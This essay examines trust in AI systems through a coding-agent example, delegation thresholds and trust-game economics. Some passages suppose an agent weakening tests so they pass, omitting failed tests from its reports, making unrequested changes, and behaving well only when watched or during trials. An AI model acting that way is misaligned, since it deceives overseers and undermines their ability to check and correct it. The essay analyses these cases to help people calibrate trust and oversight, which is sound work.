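# What it means to trust an AI system: confidence in a task or confidence in a partner over repeated dealings

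## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Researchers in psychology, computer science, philosophy and management study what leads people to trust an AI system and when they have good reason to. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) found 1,156 articles from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI. They describe the field as fragmented, partly because researchers use different concepts of trust. Older research on trust between people also uses many definitions, and Benk and colleagues cite a content analysis that covered 72 of them.

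Trusting an AI system can mean being confident enough in it to hand over a task, or expecting it to keep its commitments over a long series of dealings in which it could gain by breaking them. This difference matters in practice to anyone deciding how to use the system, though much of the other variety in what people mean by trust is harmless.

### One bug fix and a year of work

Suppose a software firm is considering a coding agent, an AI system that can read a code repository, edit files, run tests and submit changes with little human involvement. The firm first asks the agent to fix one bug by writing a patch (a small change to the code) that makes a failing test pass and breaks nothing else. An engineer will read the patch before it goes in. Some months later, the firm considers handing the same agent the whole repository for a year. The agent would pick up bug reports by itself, merge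 its own patches, and hold passwords for the build servers and the customer database.

Both times, someone in the meeting asks, "Do you trust it?" For the bug fix, this is roughly a question about the patch. How often does the agent get bugs like this one right, how bad would a wrong patch be, and would the engineer notice? The agent's results on similar bugs provide much of the answer. For the year of work, the firm also needs to know what the agent does with changes that nobody reads, whether it follows its instructions, and whether its conduct in March, when an engineer looks over most patches, predicts its conduct in November, when nobody looks and the agent has access to far more. A hypothetical 95% success rate on bug fixes would leave most of this unanswered.

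Review is one of several things that change at once between the two cases. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) isolates it by holding the patch fixed. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main concerns are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code, and the developer will catch it if not. If the agent commits the identical patch without review, the severity of a failure matters most, because nobody will notice a subtle error until the software fails in production. Consistency also starts to matter, because the same agent will make the next such decision unsupervised. V and colleagues offer this as an untested conceptual framework, but the point seems right without a test. They also describe how dependence accumulates, which it has plenty of time to do over a year. A developer who approves a design and never rereads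 it still depends on it through all the code that other agents later build on top.

The agent's discretion also changes. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that most research on trust has looked at systems that recommend or inform. When a system sends an email or modifies a file itself, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the output is correct. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an influential article in moral philosophy, describes a similar problem between people. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has been untrustworthy as a babysitter, however much goodwill he has. A coding agent that fixes a bug and then rewrites the login system unasked has overstepped in the same way. If an engineer reviews the patch, the extra changes are a nuisance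 and get rejected, but if the agent merges its own work, they are already in the product.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way, as a climber does with a rope. This definition follows the philosopher Richard Holton, who holds that relying on an event means planning on it, which a person can do while doubting that it will happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, his view has wide support. De Fine Licht and Brülde (2021), in *On Defining "Reliance" and "Trust"*, give the extreme case of a prisoner who relies on a hostile guard to smuggle him out because he has no one else and the alternative is too horrible to think about. The firm relies on the coding agent as soon as it promises a customer the fix by Thursday. This reliance doesn't imply any view about the agent's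 motives, or about whether it has any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Here, the firm may hold the attitude and the agent may have the property. Either can exist without the other, since engineers may trust an agent that writes insecure code or refuse to trust one that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Researchers call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

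Trust, trustworthiness and reliance need separate measurements, which may not agree. A questionnaire given to the engineers measures trust. Running the agent on a thousand old bugs with known solutions measures something about its trustworthiness, and the firm's records of which patches went in unread measure reliance. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes from earlier studies that reported trust and actual reliance can diverge. Benk and colleagues describe cases of "reliance without trust", where people depend on a system while trusting it very little or not at all, as an engineer might when merging a patch because the site is down.

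Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." After someone has poisoned food on the local shop's shelves, for example, customers may keep buying there, now counting on the security guards to frighten off poisoners. Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is. Candidates include goodwill, commitment and moral obligation.

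Trusting someone to do a particular thing is also different from trusting them in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour you would trust to water your plant but not to look after your daughter. Philosophers call this three-place trust because it involves a truster, a trusted party and a task. Trusting your neighbour with no task in mind is two-place trust.

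The majority view is that task-specific trust is basic and general trust derives from it. Katherine Hawley, for instance, analyses trusting someone in general as relying on them to meet whatever commitments they may have. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton object by analogy: hardly anyone thinks that loving a person consists in loving them for one thing and then another, and trust may be like love in this respect. If Hawley is right, the firm could in principle write out its trust in the agent for the year as a long list of commitments. If her critics are right, the list would leave something out. (The critics have parents and friends in mind, and it is not obvious that their argument carries over to software.)

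General trust is different from long-term trust. A traveller may trust a stranger entirely after ten minutes, while a grocer may deal with one wholesaler for thirty years and trust him only about the weight of the potatoes. The year of work is both broad and long, so the firm has two separate reasons to find it harder to judge than the bug fix.

### Repeated dealings and strategic parties

An interaction is one-off if the parties have no further dealings after it, so neither has a future interaction to consider. It is repeated if the same parties meet again and each can base its actions on what happened before. In the year of work, for example, the firm can widen the agent's access after a good month or withdraw it after a bad one.

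Doing the same thing many times is not enough to make an interaction repeated in this sense. If the agent keeps no record of earlier bugs, and the firm hands over each bug on the same terms whatever happened last time, then after ten thousand bugs the firm has had ten thousand one-off interactions. It has learned a lot about the agent's success rate, but neither side has been given a reason to behave well now for the sake of later dealings. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, observe that iteration and duration are what usually let people form strong, trusting relationships, and that an assistant with a memory of past conversations may give its user a similar sense of continuity. That observation is about the user, and it leaves open whether the prospect of future dealings gives the assistant any reason to behave well.

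It also matters whether the other party is strategic, meaning that its conduct depends on what it expects others to see, believe and do in response. A thermostat is not strategic, because it switches the heating on at 18 degrees whether or not the owner is at home and whatever the owner believes about it. If it fails, it is faulty, and working well through one winter is decent evidence that it will work well through the next.

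A building contractor sometimes acts strategically. He may do careful work where the inspector will look and cheaper work behind the plaster, or careful work everywhere because he hopes the client will hire him again. He also makes mistakes that have nothing to do with what anyone expects. So a client who finds a crooked joint has to work out whether it was a mistake or a deliberate shortcut.

A card player is strategic nearly all the time, and part of her aim is to influence what her opponents believe. If she has bet heavily only on strong cards all evening, her opponents have some evidence of how she plays, but a player saving up for one large bluff would have bet in exactly the same way. A thermostat that has worked well all winter does not raise this worry.

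A party can be strategic in this sense without malice or lying, and the definition leaves open whether it has any inner life. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) separates failures of reliability from strategic deception, and counts the selective disclosure of true facts among the risks of strategic influence. Suppose the coding agent reports that twelve tests passed and leaves out the two that failed. It may have misread the log, or it may have left them out because a clean report gets the patch merged. The engineer sees the same report either way, but the remedies differ. More practice at reading logs would help with misreading, while selective reporting calls for checks whose timing the agent cannot predict.

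People who study AI disagree about where a coding agent belongs among these three, and the question is partly empirical. The company that built and sells the agent is also a party to the arrangement, and it may be strategic even if the agent is as simple as the thermostat.

### What a definition of trust is for

De Fine Licht and Brülde complain that philosophers argue for and against definitions of trust without saying what would make one good. They propose starting from the purposes a definition should serve, some explanatory and some practical. From these they derive eight conditions, including fit with ordinary language, measurability and usefulness in making decisions. They doubt that any single definition meets all eight. For AI systems, four purposes matter most.

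A definition of trust can help someone decide whether to delegate. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model from research on human-computer interaction, in which people are more likely to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. For this purpose, trust must be something a person can compare with their own ability, so a definition close to an expected success rate is enough.

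Trust can also reduce the work of checking. If an engineer reads every line that the agent writes and reruns every test, the firm is paying for both the agent and much of the engineer's day. The firm wants to know how much of that reading it can safely stop doing. This purpose is in tension with delegation. More evidence about the agent makes the firm readier to delegate, but Manzini and colleagues report the view that the more evidence a truster has, the less they need to trust. Someone who holds that view could say that a firm that verifies everything has made trust unnecessary.

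Social scientists want a concept of trust mainly to explain why cooperation happens, why it breaks down, and why people build institutions such as courts and credit agencies to support it. A definition for this purpose has to deal with temptation, because cooperation needs no explanation when neither party could ever gain by letting the other down. It is less clear that the explanation needs trust in any rich sense. De Fine Licht and Brülde think that plain reliance may provide most of the explanation, and that trust proper may matter more for moral questions.

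The last purpose is assigning blame. A person can reasonably feel betrayed by a friend who breaks a promise, but only disappointed by a shelf that gives way and breaks a vase. De Fine Licht and Brülde define trusting someone to do something as relying on them because one judges that they see themselves as morally responsible for doing it, which is why blame follows when they fail. Suppose that in month seven the coding agent deletes the customer database. Its success rate won't help the firm decide whether anyone has wronged it, and if so, whether that was the agent, the company that sold it or the manager who handed over the password.

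### The four views

Under the task definition, trusting a system means being confident enough that it will do a stated task to hand the task over. The bug fix and the year of work differ in size and in what can go wrong, and the firm should ask for more evidence before it agrees to the year, but under this definition it is asking in both cases whether the system will do the task.

Under the repeated-play definition, trusting a system means accepting exposure, over many rounds, to a party that could gain by betrayal, because one expects it not to betray. Economists study the simplest version of this with a two-player model called the trust game. On this definition, the question of trust begins with the year of work. The reviewed bug fix involves hardly any trust, however sure the firm is of the result, because the firm is barely exposed and has no further rounds to consider.

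A third view equates trust with reduced checking. The firm trusts the agent to the extent that its engineers have stopped checking what it does, regardless of how much trust they would report on a questionnaire. A fourth view holds that people can rely on an AI system, but that trusting one is a category error because a machine lacks the motives and commitments that trust is about. On this view, the firm should ask how reliable the agent is and keep the word "trust" for the people who made it.

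The disagreement is partly about words. People holding the four views could agree on every line of the same test results and access logs and still use "trust" differently, because they want the word for different purposes. But the task and repeated-play definitions also tend to go with different expectations about the agent. Judging the year of work by results on past tasks makes sense if the agent behaves much the same whether or not anyone is watching. If its behaviour depends on who is watching and what it stands to gain, the firm could have excellent results from the reviewed months and still know little about the rest of the year.

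## Trust as enough confidence to hand over a task

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave an early version of the task definition in 1988. He wrote that to trust someone is to think the probability that he will do something helpful, or at least harmless, is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation". Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, object that this blurs trust with cooperation, since people also cooperate with colleagues they distrust if a powerful manager will punish misbehaviour. But Gambetta's definition includes most of what someone needs to decide whether to delegate a task, namely a probability of success and a threshold for when it is high enough.

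### From colleagues to autopilots

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do a particular thing that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This willingness carries no risk until the truster acts on it, as when a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account. In their model, the supervisor compares her trust in the employee with the risk she sees in the situation and hands over the account if the trust is greater, though they don't assign numbers to either.

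Mayer, Davis and Schoorman think ability, benevolence and integrity explain most of what makes a party trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer with a technical analysis but not with the first call to a major customer. Benevolence means wanting to help the truster for reasons other than profit, and integrity means sticking to principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone choosing a mentor cares about all three. A brilliant and honest manager with no attachment to her might use what she admits about her mistakes in whatever way helps the company most. A kind manager who doesn't understand the company could damage her career while trying to help.

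This theory is about parties that seem to act and react "with volition". A farmer who sows a field is taking a risk on the rain, but Mayer and colleagues say he isn't trusting anyone. An autopilot fits neither case well, because it acts on the pilot's behalf but has no attachment to the pilot. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on such machines, Lee and See describe trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. They base it on performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that).

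Performance corresponds to ability, process to integrity, and purpose to benevolence. The last change is the largest, because the operator no longer has to attribute goodwill to the machine. She needs to know what the designers intended, which they can explain in a manual. A pilot who knows that an autopilot is meant for level flight has good reason not to rely on it for a landing.

Lee and See wanted people to rely on automation only when it could do the job. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of the benefit. The crew's error is usually called misuse, and the operators' error disuse.

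Trust that matches the system's capability makes both errors less likely. Trust is poorly calibrated when it is too high or too low overall. It has poor resolution when it hardly moves even though capability changes a lot, and low specificity when it attaches to the whole system even though only some of its functions work. An engineer may correctly believe that a coding agent fixes four out of five bugs and still be badly wrong about whether it can fix the one she is working on.

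### Trust that a contract will hold

Mayer and colleagues say that the question "Do you trust them?" needs to be qualified with "trust them to do what?" *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) includes this qualification in its definition of trust. A person trusts an AI model if she believes it can keep to a particular contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract can cover any stated behaviour, such as giving correct answers, treating two groups equally or protecting private data. Jacovi and colleagues argue that all human trust in AI is contractual in this sense, and that people discussing it should state the contract. Trust also requires risk, so someone who already knows the answer to a question isn't trusting the model that gives it to her.

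Their example of a classifier that is right only half the time shows why the wording of the contract matters. If an explanation of how it works reveals that it does much better on some kinds of case, people can reasonably trust it on those, even though it seems obvious that nobody should trust it to be correct in general. With invented numbers, a coding agent might fix 95% of the bugs in one half of a repository and 5% in the other, for an average of 50%. Once the firm can tell which half a bug is in, it can reasonably trust the agent with the first half. The firm has then replaced a contract about bugs in general with one about bugs it has reason to think the agent can fix, though the agent itself hasn't improved.

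*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that contractual trust, the belief that a contract will hold, does not by itself imply appropriate trust, because the belief may have nothing to do with what the system can do. Jacovi and Miller therefore call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust based on a polished interface is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. They suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse without telling them, and measuring again. If their trust doesn't change, it was probably based on something other than the model's trustworthiness.

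Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defines a system's trustworthiness as the subjective probability, given all the evidence about its behaviour, that it will fulfil a contract. The contract specifies what inputs the system will face, what tasks it has to do with them, and a rule that counts the result as a success or a failure. Whether this probability, p, is high enough to hand over a task depends on the stakes.

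### The delegation threshold

Suppose fixing a bug is worth V to a firm, and an engineer would certainly fix it using time worth E. A coding agent will attempt the same fix for a fee F, which the firm pays whether or not the patch works. The agent succeeds with probability p, in which case the firm gets V. If it fails, the firm gets nothing and suffers a harm L, such as the cost of cleaning up after a bad patch.

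Having the engineer do the work is worth V − E. Handing it over is worth pV − (1 − p)L − F on average. Delegating is therefore better when

pV − (1 − p)L − F > V − E,

which rearranges to

p > (V − E + F + L) / (V + L).

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. Let V = 100, E = 40 and F = 10. If a bad patch does no harm beyond the wasted fee and the unfixed bug, L = 0 and the threshold is 70/100, or 0.70. If a bad patch would reach customers and do 200 worth of damage, L = 200 and the threshold is 270/300, or 0.90. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is good enough in the first case but not the second, even if the bug is identical.

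It is often easier to think about the failure rate that the firm can accept, which is 1 minus the threshold:

(E − F) / (V + L).

The highest failure rate the firm can accept is the saving from delegating divided by the difference in value between a success and a failure. The saving is 30 in both cases above, while the difference is 100 in one and 300 in the other. If the possible harm were 2,900, the firm could accept at most one failure in a hundred. If the agent cost as much as the engineer, no success rate below 100% would justify using it.

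Assuming the engineer never fails is generous to her. If she succeeds with probability q, and her failures do as much harm as the agent's, the threshold becomes q − (E − F)/(V + L). With q = 0.95 and L = 200 this is 0.85, so the firm should accept an agent somewhat worse than its engineer because the agent is cheaper. This is close to the older idea that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, with an adjustment for cost.

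The threshold also depends on what would happen if the task weren't delegated. If the bug has sat in the backlog for three years and nobody will ever fix it, the alternative to delegating is worth nothing, and the agent's chance of success only has to exceed (F + L)/(V + L). That threshold is 0.70 if a bad patch would do 200 of damage but 0.10 if it would be harmless, so a neglected bug in a part of the product where mistakes don't matter is among the easiest work to hand over.

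The formula also gives one way to express V and colleagues' point that a developer needs different evidence for a patch she will read than for an identical one that goes in unread. Reading the patch reduces L, because she catches a failure before it does damage, but her time adds to F. If reading adds 15 to F and catches every bad patch, then F = 25, L = 0 and the threshold is 0.85, only slightly below the 0.90 for an unread patch.

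### Why leave motives out?

The task definition of trust includes only a probability, a task and the stakes. The best argument for it is that a person deciding whether to delegate rarely needs to know more, and that anything more is usually harder to find out. According to Shen, doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker, and gradually come to trust the device.

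Shen drops benevolence and integrity because he regards an AI system as a function that turns inputs into outputs, and a function is not a moral agent. The task definition doesn't depend on this claim, because someone who suspects that a coding agent has motives can include that suspicion in her estimate of p. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) shows how. A person assigns a probability to each of several ideas about what the system might be like. Her estimate of p is the average of what these ideas predict, weighted by their probabilities.

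For example, the firm might think it 90% likely that the agent fixes bugs in the ordinary way, with a success rate of 95%, and 10% likely that it has learned to make tests pass by weakening them, in which case only 20% of its patches really work. Then p = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, which the firm can calculate without deciding whether the agent wants anything. This is above the threshold for harmless bugs and just below the one for bugs that could do 200 of damage.

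Minimalism also makes trust easier to check. If a firm believes that an agent will fix nine out of ten bugs of a certain kind, everyone there may be able to see within a month that the belief was wrong. It is much harder to say what would show that the agent lacked goodwill. De Fine Licht and Brülde's conditions for a definition of trust include measurability and usefulness in making decisions, and the task definition does well on both.

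Trust in this sense depends on the task and its stakes, so a firm can consistently trust an agent with the test suite but not with the payment system. A firm that withdraws an agent from the payment system doesn't have to conclude that it misjudged the agent, because the possible harm may have increased.

Mayer and colleagues think that trust "must go beyond predictability". A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but a sensible employee wouldn't trust her with bad news. The point is right about predictability in general, but it doesn't count against the task definition. That definition requires confidence that the boss will take the news well, and the employee is confident that she won't.

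Zahedi and colleagues raise a harder objection. They argue that computational models usually treat trust as reliability, which is too coarse because a system might reach its goal by a process people can't understand, or might pursue goals its users don't share. A defender of the task definition can reply that the contract should cover these worries. The task would then be to fix the bug, leave the login system alone and keep customer data out of the logs, and a patch that did anything else would count as a failure.

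This reply works for small jobs, but someone has to think of each clause in advance. Shen admits that ethical principles in particular are hard to state as something a computer could score, though he would rather work on stating them than give up. The list of clauses is short for one bug but might be very long for a year of unsupervised work, and the firm would probably discover some missing clauses when the agent broke them.

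### Evidence about the next task

The most direct evidence is a record of success on similar tasks, and the length of record needed depends on the threshold. Nine successes in a row, with no failures, rule out a true success rate of 70% or less at the usual 5% significance level. Ruling out 90% or less takes 29 straight successes, and ruling out 99% or less takes 299. These figures assume that the tasks are independent and of the same kind as future ones.

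The second assumption often fails. Shen describes early medical models that did well on data from one hospital, which led people to conclude wrongly that they would do well at another. Jacovi and Miller say that an evaluation deserves trust only if its data represent the cases the system will face, conditions haven't shifted much since, and a good score means that the system can keep the contract. Each condition can fail for a coding agent. The test bugs may be tidier than the firm's own, the firm may have moved to a new framework since the evaluation, and the agent may pass a test without fixing the bug, especially if it has found a way to cheat. V and colleagues add that benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests agents on bugs from real software projects, mostly evaluate one way of using an agent. They reveal little about what happens when one agent's output becomes another's input.

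So the firm should also test the agent under changed conditions, with messier bug reports, unfamiliar code and no reviewer. If its success rate barely changes, the firm has a better reason to rely on its past record.

If bugs vary in difficulty, the firm also needs a separate p for each one rather than an average, and the agent could supply it by stating its confidence in each patch. If the agent is well calibrated, about 95% of the patches it gives 95% confidence will work, and the firm can hand over those bugs and keep the rest. This assumes that the agent has nothing to gain by overstating its confidence.

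People's impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use agents built on large language models for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Some participants could get involved in the agent's plan, in its execution, or in both. Getting involved helped them repair bad plans and fix errors, but it didn't calibrate their trust in the outcomes. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests that the plans may have misled people by looking plausible when they were wrong.

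The length of task an AI system can complete depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives them tasks, records how long skilled people need for the same work, and fits a curve relating a system's success rate to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. When METR introduced the method in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a more than tenfold difference. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty.

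Newer models have much longer horizons, so these lengths are out of date, but they illustrate how much a 50% figure leaves out. Someone who read "nearly five hours" and handed over a five-hour job would be accepting about a 50% chance of failure. The coding example needed a success rate of 70% or 90%. METR's two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a curve on which the model would reach 70% on tasks of a little over an hour and 90% on tasks of about seven minutes. METR did not publish these two lengths. They follow from the logistic shape of the curve, which may fit less well at high success rates.

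### When the user's choices change the odds

The derivation of the threshold assumes that p, the agent's success rate, is the same whatever the firm does. The firm estimates p, compares it with the threshold and decides whether to hand over the task. But if p depends on how the firm treats the agent, handing over the task may change the value the firm relied on.

Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time when an engineer reads its patches and 80% of the time when nobody does. The firm has only seen reviewed patches. It calculates a threshold of 0.90 for unreviewed work, notes that 0.95 is higher, and stops reviewing. It expects each bug to be worth 95 − 10 − 10 = 75 on average, compared with 60 if the engineer does the work. It actually gets 80 − 40 − 10 = 30. The formula is correct, but the firm used the success rate for reviewed patches as p.

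People do sometimes behave like this, and checking on them doesn't always help. Mayer and colleagues cite the suggestion that an employee may take constant monitoring as a sign of distrust and double-cross her supervisor whenever she can. The supervisor, expecting this, keeps monitoring her. Her behavior then depends both on whether he is watching now and on how much he has watched her before.

Defenders of the task definition can reply that, for most tools, p doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking. A pacemaker doesn't become less reliable when its owner stops checking his pulse. A navigation system doesn't drift more when the crew stops watching it, although the drift does far more damage if nobody notices. Checking these tools changes L, the harm from a failure, but not how often they fail. Shen makes the same argument about AI models, which he calls "memoryless" because a model always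 produces the same output given the same input, including any random seed. Jacovi and Miller also treat each interaction as independent of earlier ones, but they do so to keep their model simple and leave people's history with a system to future work.

Shen's argument is weaker than it seems. The same input produces the same output, but the agent may not get the same input when its work is reviewed as when it isn't. It may be able to tell from the repository's settings whether a human has to approve its changes, and an agent with notes from earlier sessions has a record of the firm's past behaviour. A deterministic program could respond to either. We would have to examine real systems to learn whether they do, because knowing that they are computer programs doesn't settle it.

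A defender can still handle many such cases by measuring p under the conditions that will hold after the handover. If the firm plans to stop reviewing, it can let the agent work for a while as though nobody were reviewing, then inspect a sample of the patches later. This works if the agent can't tell the trial from the actual handover. If it can, and it behaves well in trials because it expects more freedom afterwards, even a long, spotless record may not give the firm the p it needs.

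## Trust as a bet on a partner in repeated dealings

The repeated-play definition of trust applies only to parties that could gain by betrayal. If a party has nothing to gain by letting you down, you may need to know how competent it is, but you don't need to trust it. An agent that behaves well in trials because it expects more freedom afterwards is therefore a normal case for this definition, though it is an awkward exception for the task definition.

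The best argument for this restriction is that other words already cover the rest. Whether a thermostat will work in January is a question of reliability, which engineers know how to measure. Now suppose a grocer pays a wholesaler in advance for sacks of potatoes and has no time to weigh them. The wholesaler is able to fill the sacks and has done so for years, but he would make more money this week by leaving each one five kilos short. The grocer can't tell from his ability whether he will cheat her. She needs to know what might hold him back, such as the hope of future orders or a conscience, and people usually have reasons of this sort in mind when they say they trust a supplier.

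Because the wholesaler can be tempted to cheat, the grocer's actions also affect how he behaves. Testing a thermostat gives its owner information without changing the thermostat. But if the wholesaler knows that the grocer sometimes weighs a sack and would stop buying if it were light, he has a reason to fill the sacks she doesn't weigh. A defender of the task definition can allow for this by estimating a separate p for each policy the grocer might adopt, but then needs a theory of how p depends on the policy, which game theory provides.

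### The trust game

In the trust game, the first player decides whether to trust the second, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. The economist David Kreps used a version of it in a 1990 chapter on corporate culture. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a summary of the chapter, gives payoffs for a buyer and a seller. Both get 0 if the buyer doesn't trust the seller. If she trusts him and he honours that trust, both get 1. If he abuses it, she loses 1 and he gets 2.

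If they play only once, the buyer can predict that the seller will abuse her trust, because he prefers 2 to 1. She therefore shouldn't offer it, and both get 0, although both would have preferred 1.

*Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) lists four conditions that game theorists usually require of a trust game. The truster must end up worse off than if she had not trusted when the other party betrays her (exposure), and better off when the other party honours her trust (improvement). The other party must gain more by betraying trust than by honouring it (temptation), but more by honouring it than by never being trusted (mutual gain). A bug fix that an engineer will review hardly meets the exposure condition, because she will catch a bad patch. A thermostat fails the temptation condition because it has nothing to gain by betraying trust.

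### When honouring trust pays

Suppose the grocer orders every week and will stop for good the first time she finds a short sack. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let R be what the wholesaler earns from her in a week when he fills the sacks, and T what he earns in the week he cheats. He earns nothing from her in the weeks after that. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that he gives to next week's earnings relative to this week's. Earnings two weeks away have weight δ², and so on.

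If he always fills the sacks, his earnings are worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If he cheats now, he gets T and then nothing. Honouring her trust therefore pays if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − R/T.

With Kreps's payoffs, R = 1 and T = 2, the minimum is 1/2. If cheating is more profitable, with T = 3, the minimum rises to 2/3. At exactly 2/3, all the wholesaler's honest weeks from now on are worth three weeks' profit, the same as he could make by cheating once. The comparison is the same every week, so if he has no reason to cheat today, he has no reason to plan on it later.

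δ depends on both the wholesaler's patience and how likely he thinks another order is. If he is perfectly patient but thinks there is always a one in three chance that the current order is the last, his δ is 2/3. If he gives next week's money a weight of 0.95 and thinks it 90% likely that she will order again, his δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

The minimum δ depends on the ratio of R to T, so it stays the same if every order doubles in size but rises if only the temptation grows. If the grocer gives the wholesaler a key to her shop, T might rise from 3 to 30 while R stays at 1, and δ would have to be at least 0.967. A firm that gives a coding agent the password to its customer database increases the temptation in the same way, if the agent is the kind of party this model describes.

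Kreps showed that a seller doesn't need a long future to have a reason to be honest. Suppose each seller is in business for one round. He buys the name of an established business for a price p and can resell it for the same price, unless he has abused a customer's trust, which makes the name worthless. With Kreps's payoffs, an honest seller ends up with −p + 1 + p = 1 and a dishonest one with 2 − p, so honesty is more profitable if p is more than 1. The weakness, as *Kreps (1990)* notes, is that nothing outside the arrangement supports it. If buyers stopped caring about the name, it would be worth nothing and sellers would have no reason to protect it.

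### Ten dollars and a stranger

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) reports an experiment on how much trust remains when people have no future dealings to protect. In it, 32 pairs of students played a version of the trust game with real money. Both students in a pair started with $10. The first could send any part of it to the second, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the second chose how much to return. Each pair played only once, and a double-blind procedure kept everyone's choices anonymous, so nobody could build a reputation, sign a contract or punish anyone.

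A selfish second player would keep everything, and a first player who expected this would send nothing. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 first players sent something. They sent $5.16 on average, and five sent the whole $10. The second players varied much more. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and 12 returned more than their partners had sent. On average, the first players got back about 50 cents less than they sent.

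Berg and colleagues then showed a report of these results to 28 new pairs before they played. The first players sent about the same as before, $5.36 on average, but got back $6.46. The increase in the amount returned was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that knowing how others have behaved makes people more trustworthy.

These results are evidence against the view that people trust each other only because they expect to deal with each other again. Most of the first players trusted a stranger they would never knowingly meet again, and many of the strangers proved trustworthy. But so many others kept nearly everything that first players who trusted lost slightly on average.

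The amount someone sends depends on the experimental procedure as well as on how trusting they are. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, found that people sent different amounts depending on whether the experimenters paid everyone or a random selection, and on whether the other player was real or simulated. The amount that second players returned depended on how much the experimenters multiplied the money and on whether the participants were students. Johnson and Mislin's earlier analysis of 84 experiments, *Cultures of Kindness*, attributed about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% of the variance in trustworthiness to differences in the experimental procedure.

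Other experimenters have had people play several rounds with the same partner. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, found that the partner's rate of reciprocation had by far the largest effect on how people's trust changed. Information they received about the partner before the game also had some effect, but only if it concerned the partner's trustworthiness or morality. In studies that told participants whether their partner belonged to their own group, membership didn't affect how they learned from the partner's behavior.

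### When both sides know which round is the last

Suppose the grocer announces that she will retire after 50 more orders. On the last order, the wholesaler has no future business with her to protect, so he will cheat. She can foresee this, so she won't place that order. But then the 49th order becomes the last one, and he has no reason to be honest about that either. The same reasoning applies to the 48th order and every earlier one, so she should stop buying today. This argument is called backward induction.

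Hardly anyone behaves like this. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) tried to explain why in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. The prisoner's dilemma is like the trust game except that both players choose at the same time and both can gain by betrayal. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a, which is more than 1, and the other gets b, which is less than 0. If both players are selfish and rational, and this is common knowledge, they defect in every round of a game of known length. Kreps and colleagues called this result disturbing because people in many experiments cooperate for at least part of the game.

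Their solution is to suppose that the second player thinks there is a small probability *q* that the first can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. A selfish first player now has a reputation to protect. If he defects against a partner who has just cooperated, he reveals that he is selfish, backward induction applies again, and both get 0 in every remaining round. He gains at most *a* from defecting and gives up the cooperation he could have had by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat.

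Kreps and colleagues proved that the player will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain. If a = 2, b = −1 and q = 0.1, the threshold is 82 rounds. He will therefore follow tit-for-tat for at least the first 918 rounds of a 1,000-round game, and at least the first 9,918 of a 10,000-round game. They note that their bounds are not tight, so cooperation may last longer than the formula implies.

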